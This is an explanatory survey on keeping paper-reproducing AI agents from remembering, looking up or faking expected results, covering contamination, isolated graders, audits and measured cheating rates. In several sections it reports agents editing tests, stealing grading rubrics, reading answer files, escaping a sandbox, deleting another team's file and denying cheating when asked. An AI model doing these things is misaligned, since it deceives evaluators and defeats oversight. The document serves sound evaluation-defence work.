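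For the table with twenty digits, *β* is 10⁻²⁰ if all tables are equally likely. If the agent is told only whether each submission passes or fails, and it is still trying after nine submissions, all nine must have failed. There is only one possible series of replies, so its tenth guess is still almost certain to fail. With cell-by-cell feedback, each of the 10²⁰ tables leads to a different series of replies, so *K* × *β* is 1 and the limit gives no protection.

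A single accuracy figure needs more care, even with pass or fail verdicts. If one guess has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five guesses passes can be as high as 25%. Even if every honest agent passed within five attempts, the ratio would be only about 4, compared with 18 for one attempt. This is another reason to limit the number of submissions and publish how many the agent used. The grader should also add together the attempts of all agents that can share what they learn. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found a related problem with the Ladder, which needs more test data in proportion to the number of accounts a participant has.

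The competition site Kaggle, as Blum and Hardt describe it, splits its test data in two and uses one part for the public leaderboard and the other for the final ranking. A grader could similarly split a table of results, giving cell-by-cell feedback on one half and a single verdict on the other. The detailed feedback could help an agent discover that it had forgotten to correct its p-values, and the correction would fix both halves. But it wouldn't help an agent fill in the second half if the agent had completed the first by guessing digits until the grader confirmed them. The split would have to keep related cells together, since an agent that knows a total and all but one of its parts can calculate the missing number.

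## Answers the agent remembers or looks up

The agent may have the expected value even when neither its files nor the grader reveals it. The model may have read the paper in training, or the agent may find it online while it works. The model's memory is fixed before the check begins and is the same in every run, whereas a lookup happens in a single run and usually leaves a trace in that run's log. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) want evaluators to report on lookups with every score, because the people who release a benchmark can't guarantee that later runs will be free of them.

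### Detecting remembered answers

Outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data, so they have to infer contamination from what the model does. One way is to write new questions equivalent to the old ones. GSM1k (2024) is a set of school maths problems modelled on GSM8K, an older public test. A model should do about as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K unless it has memorised the older test's answers. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) cites GSM1k as evidence of contamination in a wide range of model families.

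A new maths problem takes minutes to write. The equivalent for the image classifier would be to change part of the experiment, such as the split between training and test images, and someone would have to run the new version to learn the right answer.

It takes less work to compare papers from before and after the model's training cutoff, as Kohler and colleagues did with ten economics papers. Alizadeh and colleagues made the same comparison for their social science tasks. Claude Code got 93.3% right for papers published before its cutoff and 96.2% for later ones, while Codex got 62.9% and 62.5%. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to rediscover published findings, also found no consistent advantage on older papers when it compared tasks of similar difficulty. Its analysis is coarse because cutoff dates are approximate and the groups were small.

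These results are less reassuring than they look. The agents in the social science study had the authors' data and code, and Claude Code was already right more than nine times in ten, so memory could have improved its score only slightly. Codex had more room to improve, but the researchers had removed identifying details from the files, which makes a paper harder to remember.

The difference is much larger when memory is the only source of answers. BrowseComp is a public test of 1,266 questions that are supposed to require long web searches. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that one model, without any tools, answered 44.5% of them correctly in at least one of four attempts. On 335 new questions that depended on facts less than 90 days old, every model scored under 2%. The new questions were also deliberately obscure, so recency can't explain the whole drop. Some of the old answers may also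 have come from general knowledge rather than a leaked copy of the test.

A memory test for a verification agent should therefore remove every other way of getting the answer. The guessing test by Ye and colleagues came close, but its agents still had the masked paper. A low score on such a test does not prove that the model has forgotten the paper, because it might recall the number if the question were worded differently.

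### Reconstructing hidden text

A third method is to ask the model for text that it could know only from training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the best-known recent case. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from open-source software, and hidden tests check whether a model has fixed them. Developers had used it as a standard measure of coding ability since 2024.

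OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about every task. GPT-5 could see the official fix and had up to 15 turns to find out what the other model remembered. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information the other model gave. For the worst cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer in its questions. Each of the three models reproduced the official fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

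OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks were affected, so the effect on scores is unclear. But it found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed. Many of these flawed tasks had tests that demanded details missing from the task description, which a model could supply from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter with a particular name, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and stopped reporting its scores on it.

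It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it found fewer and milder cases of contamination. OpenAI later audited that benchmark and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, so it was not a sound test despite having less contamination.

An agent reproducing a paper may also remember a missing parameter. Suppose the paper on the image classifier omits the learning rate, and the agent remembers it from the paper's code. This helps the agent run the right experiment, and the accuracy it reports is still a measurement. An information barrier only has to hide the paper's reported accuracy of 84.3%. In a coding benchmark, the remembered detail can't be separated from the answer in this way because it is part of the answer.

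Reconstruction works better for text than for single numbers. A model that recites a whole comment has almost certainly seen it, but it may have just guessed a number like "84.3%". Asking for a full row of the results table would be a more convincing test than asking for one number.

In a related test, Alizadeh and colleagues asked their agents to identify the 54 papers from the anonymised files. Claude Code got the title, authors, journal and year all right for six papers (11.1%), and Codex for none. This suggests that the agents seldom recognised a study from its files. But someone who asks an agent to verify a paper normally tells it which paper, so the agent could remember the result without recognising the files.

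A low match rate can also put an upper limit on how often an agent remembered or copied the published results. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, had Claude Opus 4.7 reanalyse the data behind one central claim from each of 180 studies. The model could read the whole paper but was told to compute the statistic from the data. Its average effect size over five runs was within 0.05 of the published one in 24% of the 169 studies with a usable result. When the model could read only the abstract, the figure was 22%. If it had usually repeated published results, it would have matched far more often. This limit is only rough, because an average over five runs can hide one or two copied values.

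### Headline numbers and table cells

Models recall text more reliably the more often it appears in their training data. The 84.3% is in the paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion, and probably in a blog post, on a leaderboard and in the comparison tables of later papers. A coefficient in the fourth column of an appendix table may appear only once, in a PDF that lost its column layout when converted to text. To recall it, the model would also have to connect the number with the right row and column, whereas the sentence "the classifier reaches 84.3%" already states what the number describes.

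*LiveBrowseComp* accounted for fame by excluding widely covered news events, even those only days old, because later rounds of training can quickly add such facts to a model. None of the studies above measured recall of both headline numbers and table cells from the same papers, so the size of the difference in recall is unknown.

The choice of which number to check could matter a great deal. Suppose an agent remembers the headline number for 30% of papers but any given table cell for only 1%, and otherwise guesses within the tolerance 5% of the time. Without running the experiment, it then matches the headline number 33.5% of the time and the table cell about 6% of the time. If an honest run matches 90% of the time, the ratio from the first section is 2.7 for the headline number and 15 for the table cell.

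Readers mostly want to know whether the headline number is right, so a check can't skip it. The grader could ask for it together with less famous results that an agent would already have from the same training run, such as the classifier's accuracy on each type of image. An agent that only remembered the 84.3% would have to invent those other results.

### Finding the answer online

An agent with internet access can look up an answer instead of remembering it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, searched the logs of its past evaluations for agents that had done this. One of the benchmarks was Cybench, whose challenges come from hacking competitions and are solved by finding a secret string. Competitors often publish their solutions after a competition. Across 40 challenges, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 succeeded by finding a string or a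 walkthrough online, and one in which o3, an older OpenAI model, did so.

On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice read a newer version of the software that already contained a fix for the bug. Claude Opus 4 sometimes looked at later changes in the repository's history, which requires no internet access, but CAISI found no case where it opened the official fix. Hamin and Edelman, who wrote the account, estimate that at least 0.3% of the Cybench logs and 0.1% of the SWE-bench Verified logs contain successful lookups.

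These averages hide differences between models. Most models in the comparison never succeeded by looking up a solution, and the ones that did were among the more capable. Models tried to solve tasks in unintended ways, including guessing, much more often than they succeeded by doing so. The logs are from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may have quite different rates.

An agent reproducing a result can also find the expected answer in the repository's history. If someone deletes `results/table2.csv` from the classifier's code release but leaves the history in place, the old file is still there. The agent should therefore get a copy of the code without its history.

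Rates are higher on question-and-answer tests. Han and colleagues tested three search agents from Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. For about 3% of the questions, the agents retrieved copies of the test from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. In one case, the agent worked out its own answer, then found a different one in the dataset and submitted that instead.

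Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for leaks on exam-preparation pages and forums as well as dataset sites. They separated three kinds: links to benchmark material, pages with the question's text or source, and pages with both the question and its answer. The agent they studied most closely, Tongyi Deep Research, found the answer to almost a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older test based on medical entrance exams. It got about 97% of these right, compared with 84% of the questions for which its searches returned only links to benchmark material. The researchers estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4% on the tests they studied.

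Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 corrects the model's BrowseComp results. An improved detection system flagged 11 unintended solutions in a run with several cooperating agents. Anthropic blocked the leaked sources and reran those 11 questions, and the model still got 8 right. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. In a run with a single agent, the improved system found three more cases that the original had missed, and Anthropic marked them as wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, Anthropic also found 11 cases in the run with several agents, but only 5 answers were still right after it removed the leaks.

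| Test and agent | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, several models (CAISI) | Successes through online solutions | At least 0.3% of logs |
| SWE-bench Verified, several models (CAISI) | Successes through newer code | At least 0.1% of logs |
| BrowseComp, Claude Opus 4.6 with several agents (Anthropic) | Unintended solutions | 0.9% of questions |
| MedXpertQA, Tongyi (Wang, Zhang and colleagues) | Answer found online | 0.9% of questions |
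| Humanity's Last Exam, Perplexity agents (Han and colleagues) | Copy of the test retrieved | About 3.4% of questions |
| MedMCQA, Tongyi (Wang, Zhang and colleagues) | Answer found online | 24% of questions |

The rows count different things, so they can't be used to rank the agents. How often an agent finds answers also depends heavily on how it searches. On MedQA, another medical test, Tongyi found the answers to fewer than 3% of the questions, while Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions.

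A published paper's results are probably easier to look up than the answers to any of these tests, because authors want people to find their results, while benchmark designers usually try to keep the answers from spreading. An agent that searches for the classifier's name to learn how to install it may see 84.3% in the first search result. The low rates in the table are therefore a poor guide to how often an agent checking a paper would come across the expected result.

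The 8 answers that Claude Opus 4.6 got right again suggest that the lookups made little difference to its capability score, because the model could mostly have answered anyway. In a reproduction, though, a number from the web is no evidence about the experiment, even if the agent could have computed it.

Pages that agents find today can also enter the training data of later models. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports a web search for 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test. For 13.8% of them, the search results contained a substantial part of the question and the exact answer. The study calls these questions contaminated, but its search only shows that a model could have seen them during training.

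### Cutting or filtering the network

Turning off internet access prevents most lookups but doesn't stop agents from remembering answers. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, agents used the internet mostly to install software. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations offline, but in its cybersecurity evaluations, agents can still install packages and visit approved sites.

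For a machine learning paper, someone would first have to download the dataset, any pretrained models and the right version of every software package. This is a lot of work, especially for an old paper, because the agent often discovers which packages are missing only when the code crashes. Letting the agent install packages freely would again let it obtain a little of what it shouldn't see, since o3 got some of the newer code through a package manager. A local store of packages with fixed versions would prevent this.

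An offline agent also can't read the papers cited by the paper it is checking. If the methods section describes the training procedure only by citing an earlier paper, the agent needs that paper. Whoever prepares the task could include it, after checking that it doesn't also report the result.

Telling the agent not to search is much easier than isolating it. CAISI recommends clear rules, partly so that different models attempt the same task, but also wants evaluators to enforce them. Angulo and colleagues don't accept instructions as a safeguard, because a test's integrity can't depend on whether the system being tested obeys. They also point out that isolation can fail, as it did in July 2026, when models in a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox.

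Blocking particular sites leaves the rest of the web available. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. But copies of a test appear on other sites, and Anthropic had to extend its list of blocked sources after the BrowseComp run. For a published paper, a blocklist would have to include the publisher, preprint servers, the authors' websites, code hosts, news coverage and every later paper that cites the result.

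A date filter, which lets the agent open only pages from before the paper first appeared, may suit published papers better. The agent can still read the earlier literature and most of the software documentation, but it loses later corrections and advice on newer hardware. Han and colleagues tried such a filter with Perplexity's agents, which scored lower on two of the three tests than with unrestricted search. Pages with missing or wrong dates can also get through the filter.

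Filtering can also make agents worse at honest work. In *LiveBrowseComp*, six models could search documents from which the researchers had removed everything that supported the right answer. They answered 6.2% of the questions on average, compared with 26.1% without a search tool. The irrelevant pages seem to have led them away from answers they already had. A verification agent that searches for a missing setting could be misled in the same way, so complete isolation with well-chosen documents may be better than a heavily filtered web.

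### Results that nobody has published

An agent cannot remember or look up a number that has never been public. A conference could have agents check papers during peer review, while only the authors and the grader know the results. The authors would have to hold back their preprint until the check was finished, but many would refuse because they want credit for being first. Publishing the agents' logs could also leak the results.

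Keeping a result secret doesn't keep all related information from the model. Angulo and colleagues distinguish five kinds of contamination and argue that a private test set prevents only the first, in which the test item itself was in the training data. The model may also have learned the material behind the item, an outcome that became known later, or a familiar pattern that the item follows. In the fifth kind, the model looks up the answer during the test. For an unpublished result of 84.3%, the training data may include the authors' workshop paper from the previous year, and it does include the scores of similar classifiers.

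This remedy doesn't work for a paper that is already public. The grader could ask for a result that nobody has reported, such as the classifier's accuracy with half the training data, but it would then need a reference value to check the agent's answer. If getting that value means training the classifier, the grader has to do most of the agent's task itself.

If the authors saved their predictions, the grader can avoid this problem by testing the agent on an unpublished breakdown of the published result, such as the accuracy on photographs taken at night. The grader can calculate this in a few seconds. As long as the agent can't open the predictions file, it has to train a classifier whose strengths and weaknesses resemble the original's.

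### Artificial worlds

The most thorough way to keep an agent from remembering or looking up the answer is to invent a world in which the answer is different. In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, Chauhan (2026) built pairs of simulated worlds for a benchmark called Synthetic Universes. One world in each pair follows a familiar law of physics and the other follows an altered version. In one pair, gravity weakens with the square of the distance in the familiar world and with the distance to the power of 2.3 in the altered one. The agent gets measurements with neutral labels and has to find the law. If it reports the familiar law in the altered world, it may be relying on memory.

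The grader checks whether the reported law predicts new data and, separately, whether it has the right form. Chauhan had graded 22 of 60 planned trials, all with a Claude Code agent. In the 20 trials set in altered worlds, the agent's law predicted the new data 8 times and had the right form 5 times.

In one trial, air resistance grew with speed to the power of 1.6. The agent calculated a power of about 1.54 but reported the familiar law, with a power of 1, because it was simpler. The familiar law still passed the prediction test. When checking a paper, a verification agent could similarly measure 81.0% but report a figure closer to the one it remembers.

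The study can't show how often memory causes such errors. Only two of the graded trials were in familiar worlds, too few for a comparison, and Chauhan draws no conclusion about the effect of prior knowledge. One group of worlds also had an unintended simple solution, so invented worlds need checking too. Chauhan calls the benchmark "contamination-resistant, not contamination-proof", since a model may still have learned the general form of such laws.

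For someone who wants to verify a real paper, the main drawback of an artificial world is that it provides no evidence about the paper. It can show how often an agent reports what it measured when the measurement contradicts its expectation. If the agent behaves similarly in both settings, that rate would help a reader decide how much to trust the agent's report on the image classifier.

A small change to the real experiment could help the grader detect a remembered or looked-up answer and still test the paper's result. Suppose the test images fall into ten classes, and the grader secretly gives a fifth of them a wrong label at random. If the paper correctly reports 84.3% accuracy, its classifier should now score about 67.8%, which the grader can calculate without training anything. An agent that reports 84.3% has probably remembered the number or looked it up. If the agent also submits its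 predictions, the grader can score them against the correct labels to check whether the paper's result holds.

The method only works for experiments where the effect of the change is predictable, as it is for test labels but not for most regressions. An agent could avoid the altered labels by downloading the original dataset, so it must not have network access. An honest agent might also notice the wrong labels and report them, which the grader should count in its favour.

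## Keeping answer keys and graders out of reach

It is often easiest to store the expected values on the computer where the agent works, but the agent may then be able to open the file with a single command. An instruction not to open the file works only if the agent follows it. Storing the file on a machine that the agent can't connect to keeps the values hidden whether or not the agent follows instructions.

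The grader needs protection too, because an agent that can edit the comparison program can pass without learning the 84.3%. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) built a benchmark that measures tampering with the evaluation separately from reading held-out data during training. Some safeguards stop only one of these. For example, an agent can't change a write-protected answer key but can still read it.

### Instructions without enforcement

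Telling agents not to cheat helps. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking challenges under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest prompt, which listed prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still passed some challenges by cheating, and for four models an instruction increased cheating. Cheating methods also shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's own infrastructure.

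If agents with no run of their own copied the expected value at these rates and otherwise guessed it 5% of the time, the instruction would raise the match ratio from about 2.5 to 6.9. When no agent could reach the value, the ratio was 18.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) used both a written rule and a physical barrier to restrict agents' use of data. The agents had to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They could evaluate their programs on a labelled file, but the rules didn't allow them to train on it. The final score used another million flights, which the agents couldn't access. The finished program broke the data rules in 10 of 312 runs, but no agent saw the hidden flights.

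Those 10 runs included the seven highest scores. The score was the chance that a program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Excluding the rule-breaking runs lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770, so even rare breaches can matter a great deal if someone picks the best of many runs.

The hidden flights didn't expose the rule-breaking, because the labelled file came from the same year and training on it improved the predictions. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found the breaches by tracing how every finished program used the labels. They point out that their rules didn't explicitly warn against exploiting the file. They cite a study by Chen and colleagues in which such a warning mostly stopped agents from exploiting public labels.

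A rule can also be too broad. CAISI once told agents not to look up "any additional information" about a software vulnerability. But it considered downloading the source code legitimate, so the rule put agents that obeyed it at a disadvantage.

### Tests that agents can pass only by cheating

The best controlled comparison of different levels of access comes from programming. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took coding tasks with automatic tests and altered the tests to contradict the task description. If a function should return 2 for some input, an altered test might require 3. Agents were told to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so the share of tasks an agent passed was its cheating rate.

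The researchers used 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and 103 shorter programming problems. They made two altered versions of each, one with a single wrong expected value and one with tests that contradicted each other. They discarded any altered software task whose tests passed with the official fix or with no changes to the code.

When GPT-5 could read and edit the tests, it cheated on 76% of the software tasks whose tests had one wrong value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On the shorter problems with one wrong value, it cheated on 2.9%. Zhong and colleagues then restricted access to the tests on the software tasks. In the read-only condition, they undid any changes to the tests before scoring.

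| Access to the tests | Successful cheating | Score on the unaltered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Read and edit | With contradictory tests: GPT-5 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50%, o3 49% | High |
| Read only | Lower, especially for Claude Opus 4.1 | About as high |
| Hidden | Near zero | Lower |

An agent that can't see the altered test doesn't know which wrong answer to give, so the near-zero rate doesn't show that hiding the tests made the agents more honest. The few remaining passes mostly seem to have come from code general enough to handle unexpected tests.

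Making the tests read-only worked well against Claude Opus 4.1 because it cheated mainly by editing them. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods, including code that recognises a particular test and returns the answer needed to pass it. An agent can write such code if it can read the test. Copying an expected result such as 84.3% also takes only read access, so write protection would do almost nothing to protect an answer key.

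Hiding the tests probably lowered honest scores because the tests also explain what the task requires. A verification agent similarly needs the authors' evaluation script to see how they calculated accuracy, but the script doesn't have to contain the expected value.

On the shorter problems, Zhong and colleagues compared prompts that all banned changes to the tests but differed in their other instructions. With contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the strictest prompt. The rates in the table come from a similarly strict prompt, so such instructions were much less effective on the larger software tasks.

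Letting agents flag a task for human attention and end the run worked better there. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. A verification agent should have the same option when its training run fails. These models date from 2025, so the exact rates are out of date.

Evaluators can show an agent some tests and hide others. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) hid up to 30% of each problem's tests without telling the agents. Code that only returns the visible answers should fail the hidden tests, but code with an honest mistake can fail them too. The hidden tests added little to what a language model could detect by reading the solution.

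### Folders, containers and separate machines

Putting the answer key in a separate folder does not by itself stop the agent from opening it, which is why Kohler and colleagues had to audit their logs. File permissions can block the agent's user account from opening the key, but not if the agent has administrator rights, which people often grant so that it can install software.

An agent in a container can open only the folders that someone has deliberately connected. This is much safer, but containers on one computer normally share the core of its operating system, so a security flaw there could expose everything else on the computer. The container also can't protect the answer key if it is in a connected folder. Keeping the answer key on a separate machine avoids both problems as long as the agent has no network route to that machine.

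If the agent's container stores a key for the online account that holds both the training images and the expected results, the agent can use it to download either. The agent should instead have its own key that opens only the images, because some of the agents that Kouremetis tested read answer files from the evaluation infrastructure.

Even files that an agent can't open may reveal something through their names, sizes or dates. A results file called `accuracy_84.3.json` would give away the answer in a directory listing. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) includes inferring an answer from information around the task as one of the shortcuts available to agents.

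Running the grader only after the agent has finished is a simple way to remove many of these risks. The agent submits its result, and the system copies the submission and shuts down the agent's container, which stops any programs still running in it. The grader loads the expected value only after the shutdown. If the container stayed open, a program the agent left running could change the submission or interfere with the grading.

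The final scoring should use fresh copies of files that the agent needs to read, such as the evaluation script, so that any changes the agent made to its own copies don't affect the score. CAISI notes that SWE-bench Verified tasks typically reset the tests before scoring.

Each agent should also start with an empty workspace, because a report left by an earlier agent could reveal the 84.3% or show the next agent how to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) tested the second effect in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When the agents' shared record was empty and they expected any work that passed the visible tests to count, 33% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, and still 34% among those that knew an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Deleting a bad submission from the shared record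 is therefore safer than leaving it there with a warning.

### ArchEval's separate verifier

Wang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *ArchEval v0.5*, combine several of these measures in a benchmark where agents design computer hardware. In one task, the agent writes the rule by which a processor decides what to remove from its cache, a small store of recently used data. A simulator then measures how fast the processor would run. Each attempt goes through these steps:

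1. The system creates a workspace and starts the agent, which writes its design there.
2. The agent submits the design through a program called the connector, its only route to the official simulator.
3. The system confirms that the run uses the intended test data, baseline and limits.
4. A separate container runs the official evaluation. The agent can't edit anything in it.
5. The connector returns a measurement or the type of failure, and a monitor saves the submission, the logs and the result.

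The benchmark has three settings with different amounts of help. In the easiest, the agent can submit designs repeatedly and learn from the measurements. In the other two, it can try again after a crash or a timeout, but the first valid measurement ends the session. This rule lets the agent fix broken code but prevents it from using the official score to search for a better design.

When the agent is allowed to read the simulator's source code through the connector, the connector withholds certain files. It also removes details that could reveal a reference design from the remaining files.

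Wang, Wan and colleagues list which shortcuts this separation prevents and which it doesn't. The last column shows what each shortcut would mean in a check of the image classifier.

| Shortcut | What ArchEval does | Equivalent for the image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Reading hidden reference designs | Prevents it | Opening the file with 84.3% |
| Editing the official scoring program | Prevents it | Editing the program that compares the numbers |
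| Changing the official test data or baseline | Prevents it | Replacing difficult test images |
| Passing off a score from an altered simulator as official | Prevents it | Reporting a score from an altered evaluation script |
| Fitting the design too closely to visible feedback | Relies on logs | Changing settings until the grader accepts the result |
| Exploiting a gap between the score and the aim | Relies on logs | Reaching 84.3% with a different method |
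| Copying the starter files | Relies on logs | Submitting the authors' trained model as a new one |
| Submitting a design that doesn't match its description | Relies on logs | Describing a full training run after a shorter one |

The fourth row depends on the grader measuring the submission itself, as ArchEval's grader does with a submitted design. In many reproduction checks, the verification agent just reports a number. If the agent reports 84.1%, even a perfectly isolated grader can only confirm that this is close to 84.3%. For stronger protection, the agent could submit its classifier's predictions, and the grader could calculate the accuracy from labels that the agent never had.

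The grader could also run the agent's code itself, as in ArchEval, where a submitted cache rule is a program that runs inside the verifier's container. If that container also held the answer key, the code might be able to read it. A grader for the image classifier could avoid this by running the agent's code in a container without the expected value and passing only the output to a second container for comparison.

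Agents also had trouble guessing how well their own hardware designs would perform. In the setting without a simulator, their predictions had median errors between 81% and 99%, and at most 22% of their stated ranges contained the measured value. The accuracy of an image classifier is probably much easier to guess.

Detecting the shortcuts in the lower half of the table depends on the quality of the logs. ArchEval's monitor is supposed to record whole sessions, including every tool call. But Wang, Wan and colleagues left GPT-5.5 out of one analysis because its shell commands and file actions weren't in the same record as the other agents'. An auditor would need to see those actions to find forbidden reads.

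### What an audit can prove

Song, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Closed Gates*, specify that their agents, which operate websites and apps, have no access to an environment's internal states or undisclosed verification rules. An isolation audit of this condition would check everything the agent received and try to reach those states and rules from inside its container. The barrier has failed if any attempt succeeds. If every attempt fails, the auditor has shown only that those routes are closed, and there may be others that nobody thought to try.

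A written description of a sandbox is weak evidence that it is isolated, because sandboxes often enough turn out to be less isolated than their operators intended. This happened at several laboratories in 2026, and Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports on agents that took unauthorised actions online.

If an auditor checks the logs of 300 independent runs, finds no breach, and would have noticed any that occurred, the true breach rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. If the auditor misses half of all breaches, the limit is about 2%. Calculating the limit therefore requires knowing what fraction of breaches the auditor catches.

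Language models are fairly good at detecting cheating on simple tasks. The models that Zhong and colleagues tested caught 86% to 89% of it on the shorter problems. Gabor and colleagues, who took their tasks from the same source as those problems, also found a model judge highly effective in unambiguous cases. On Zhong and colleagues' larger software tasks, the models caught only 42% to 65% of the cheating. In one case, the auditing model accepted Claude Opus 4.1's claim that a wrong answer was necessary for compatibility with older software.

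Cheating is even harder to find in long research logs. 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, describes a Meta test that used 169 research-agent logs containing cheating, which had been added artificially in most of them. The logs contained 264 commands on average, and typically only one was a cheat. The auditing models had to identify the exact commands. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an F1 score of 64.9 out of 100. All but one of the others scored below 53.

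The UK's AI Security Institute also uses a language model to look for cheating in its evaluations. The institute describes the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. Asking the agents directly is not a good substitute. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models the institute tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked.

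Atinafu and Cohen record which files an agent opens while it works. An auditor can then search the record for the answer key by name, which is easier than interpreting hundreds of commands. The record has to cover every program the agent starts, and it doesn't show what the agent learned from files it was allowed to open.

Planting a false answer, such as 61.7% in place of 84.3%, can make detection more reliable. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds shortcuts into tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. A planted answer would miss an agent that opened the file but didn't trust the answer, or one that found the real value by another route.

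### How often current agents cheat

Concern about agents tampering with graders grew in 2025, when the evaluation organisation METR tested o3. According to Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, METR found cheating in 7 of 164 attempts on one set of tasks. Counting those attempts would have put o3's score well above expert performance. Zhong and colleagues cite another METR finding, that models misled the scoring program by replacing the function that measured time.

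Newer models still try to cheat. In early 2026, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 did so in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) adds that the model tried various elaborate ways to steal the grading rubric from the testing software. This is the closest parallel to a verification agent looking for the expected value, but the evidence comes from a single unfinished benchmark, and the 80% figure counts attempts to cheat, not successes.

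The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security firm Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table also includes rates from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
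| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences are large, but the individual rates are imprecise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average can also hide cheating concentrated in one scenario, since a model that cheated in 20% of its runs on that scenario and never on the other 24 would also score 0.8%.

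Faisal lists three kinds of behaviour that counted as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a large file another team was still using, which is harmful but involves no answer key or grader. The overall rates combine all three kinds, so Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of 62.8% is only an upper limit on how often it tampered with a scorer in these scenarios.

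A verification agent may be more likely to cheat than the agents in these tests, because its task makes clear that a specific number exists and that matching it means success. Choosing a model with a low cheating rate should still help, but it doesn't replace isolation. If an agent cheated in 0.8% of runs and a conference used it to check 5,000 claims, about 40 checks would involve cheating, and the organizers wouldn't know which ones.

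## Results that are invented rather than copied

Isolation can keep an agent from reading the 84.3%, but an agent whose training run has crashed can still invent a plausible accuracy. Whether that number passes depends on what the grader compares it with. In the earlier tolerance example, a guess passed 5% of the time when the tolerance was half a percentage point, and 42% of the time when it was 5% of the value. Nearly every guess passes if the grader checks only whether the new classifier beat the baseline, and every guess passes if nobody compares the number with anything.

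Invented results are least likely to match when the agent has to supply many related numbers to a narrow tolerance. But an invented result that doesn't match can be mistaken for a failed replication. Suppose every paper is correct, real reruns match 90% of the time, and invented results match 5% of the time. If one agent in ten invents its result, mismatches from real reruns make up 9% of all checks, and mismatches from invented results make up 9.5%. More than half of the apparent failures would then come from agents that never ran the experiment. A grader therefore needs evidence of a real run before it reports either a match or a mismatch.

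### How often AI-written papers contain fabrications

Most of the evidence about invented results comes from agents that write their own papers. Their results are new, so there is no expected value to compare them with.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues' *FABSCORE* examined 144 such papers that came with code. A coding agent lists every number in a paper's tables and results sections, along with the figure labels, and treats each as a claim. It checks the code and any saved logs for contradictions. If that doesn't settle a claim, it runs the experiment. Each of the 6,978 claims gets one of six verdicts.

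| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The code, the logs or a new run supports the claim | 50.0% |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from the paper's description | 1.4% |
| Experiment fabrication | The code carries out a different procedure | 16.8% |
| Result fabrication | The reported number differs from what the code produced | 3.0% |
| No code files | The agent found no relevant code | 28.8%, with the next row |
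| Insufficient evidence | The agent found code, but it didn't settle the claim | Included above |

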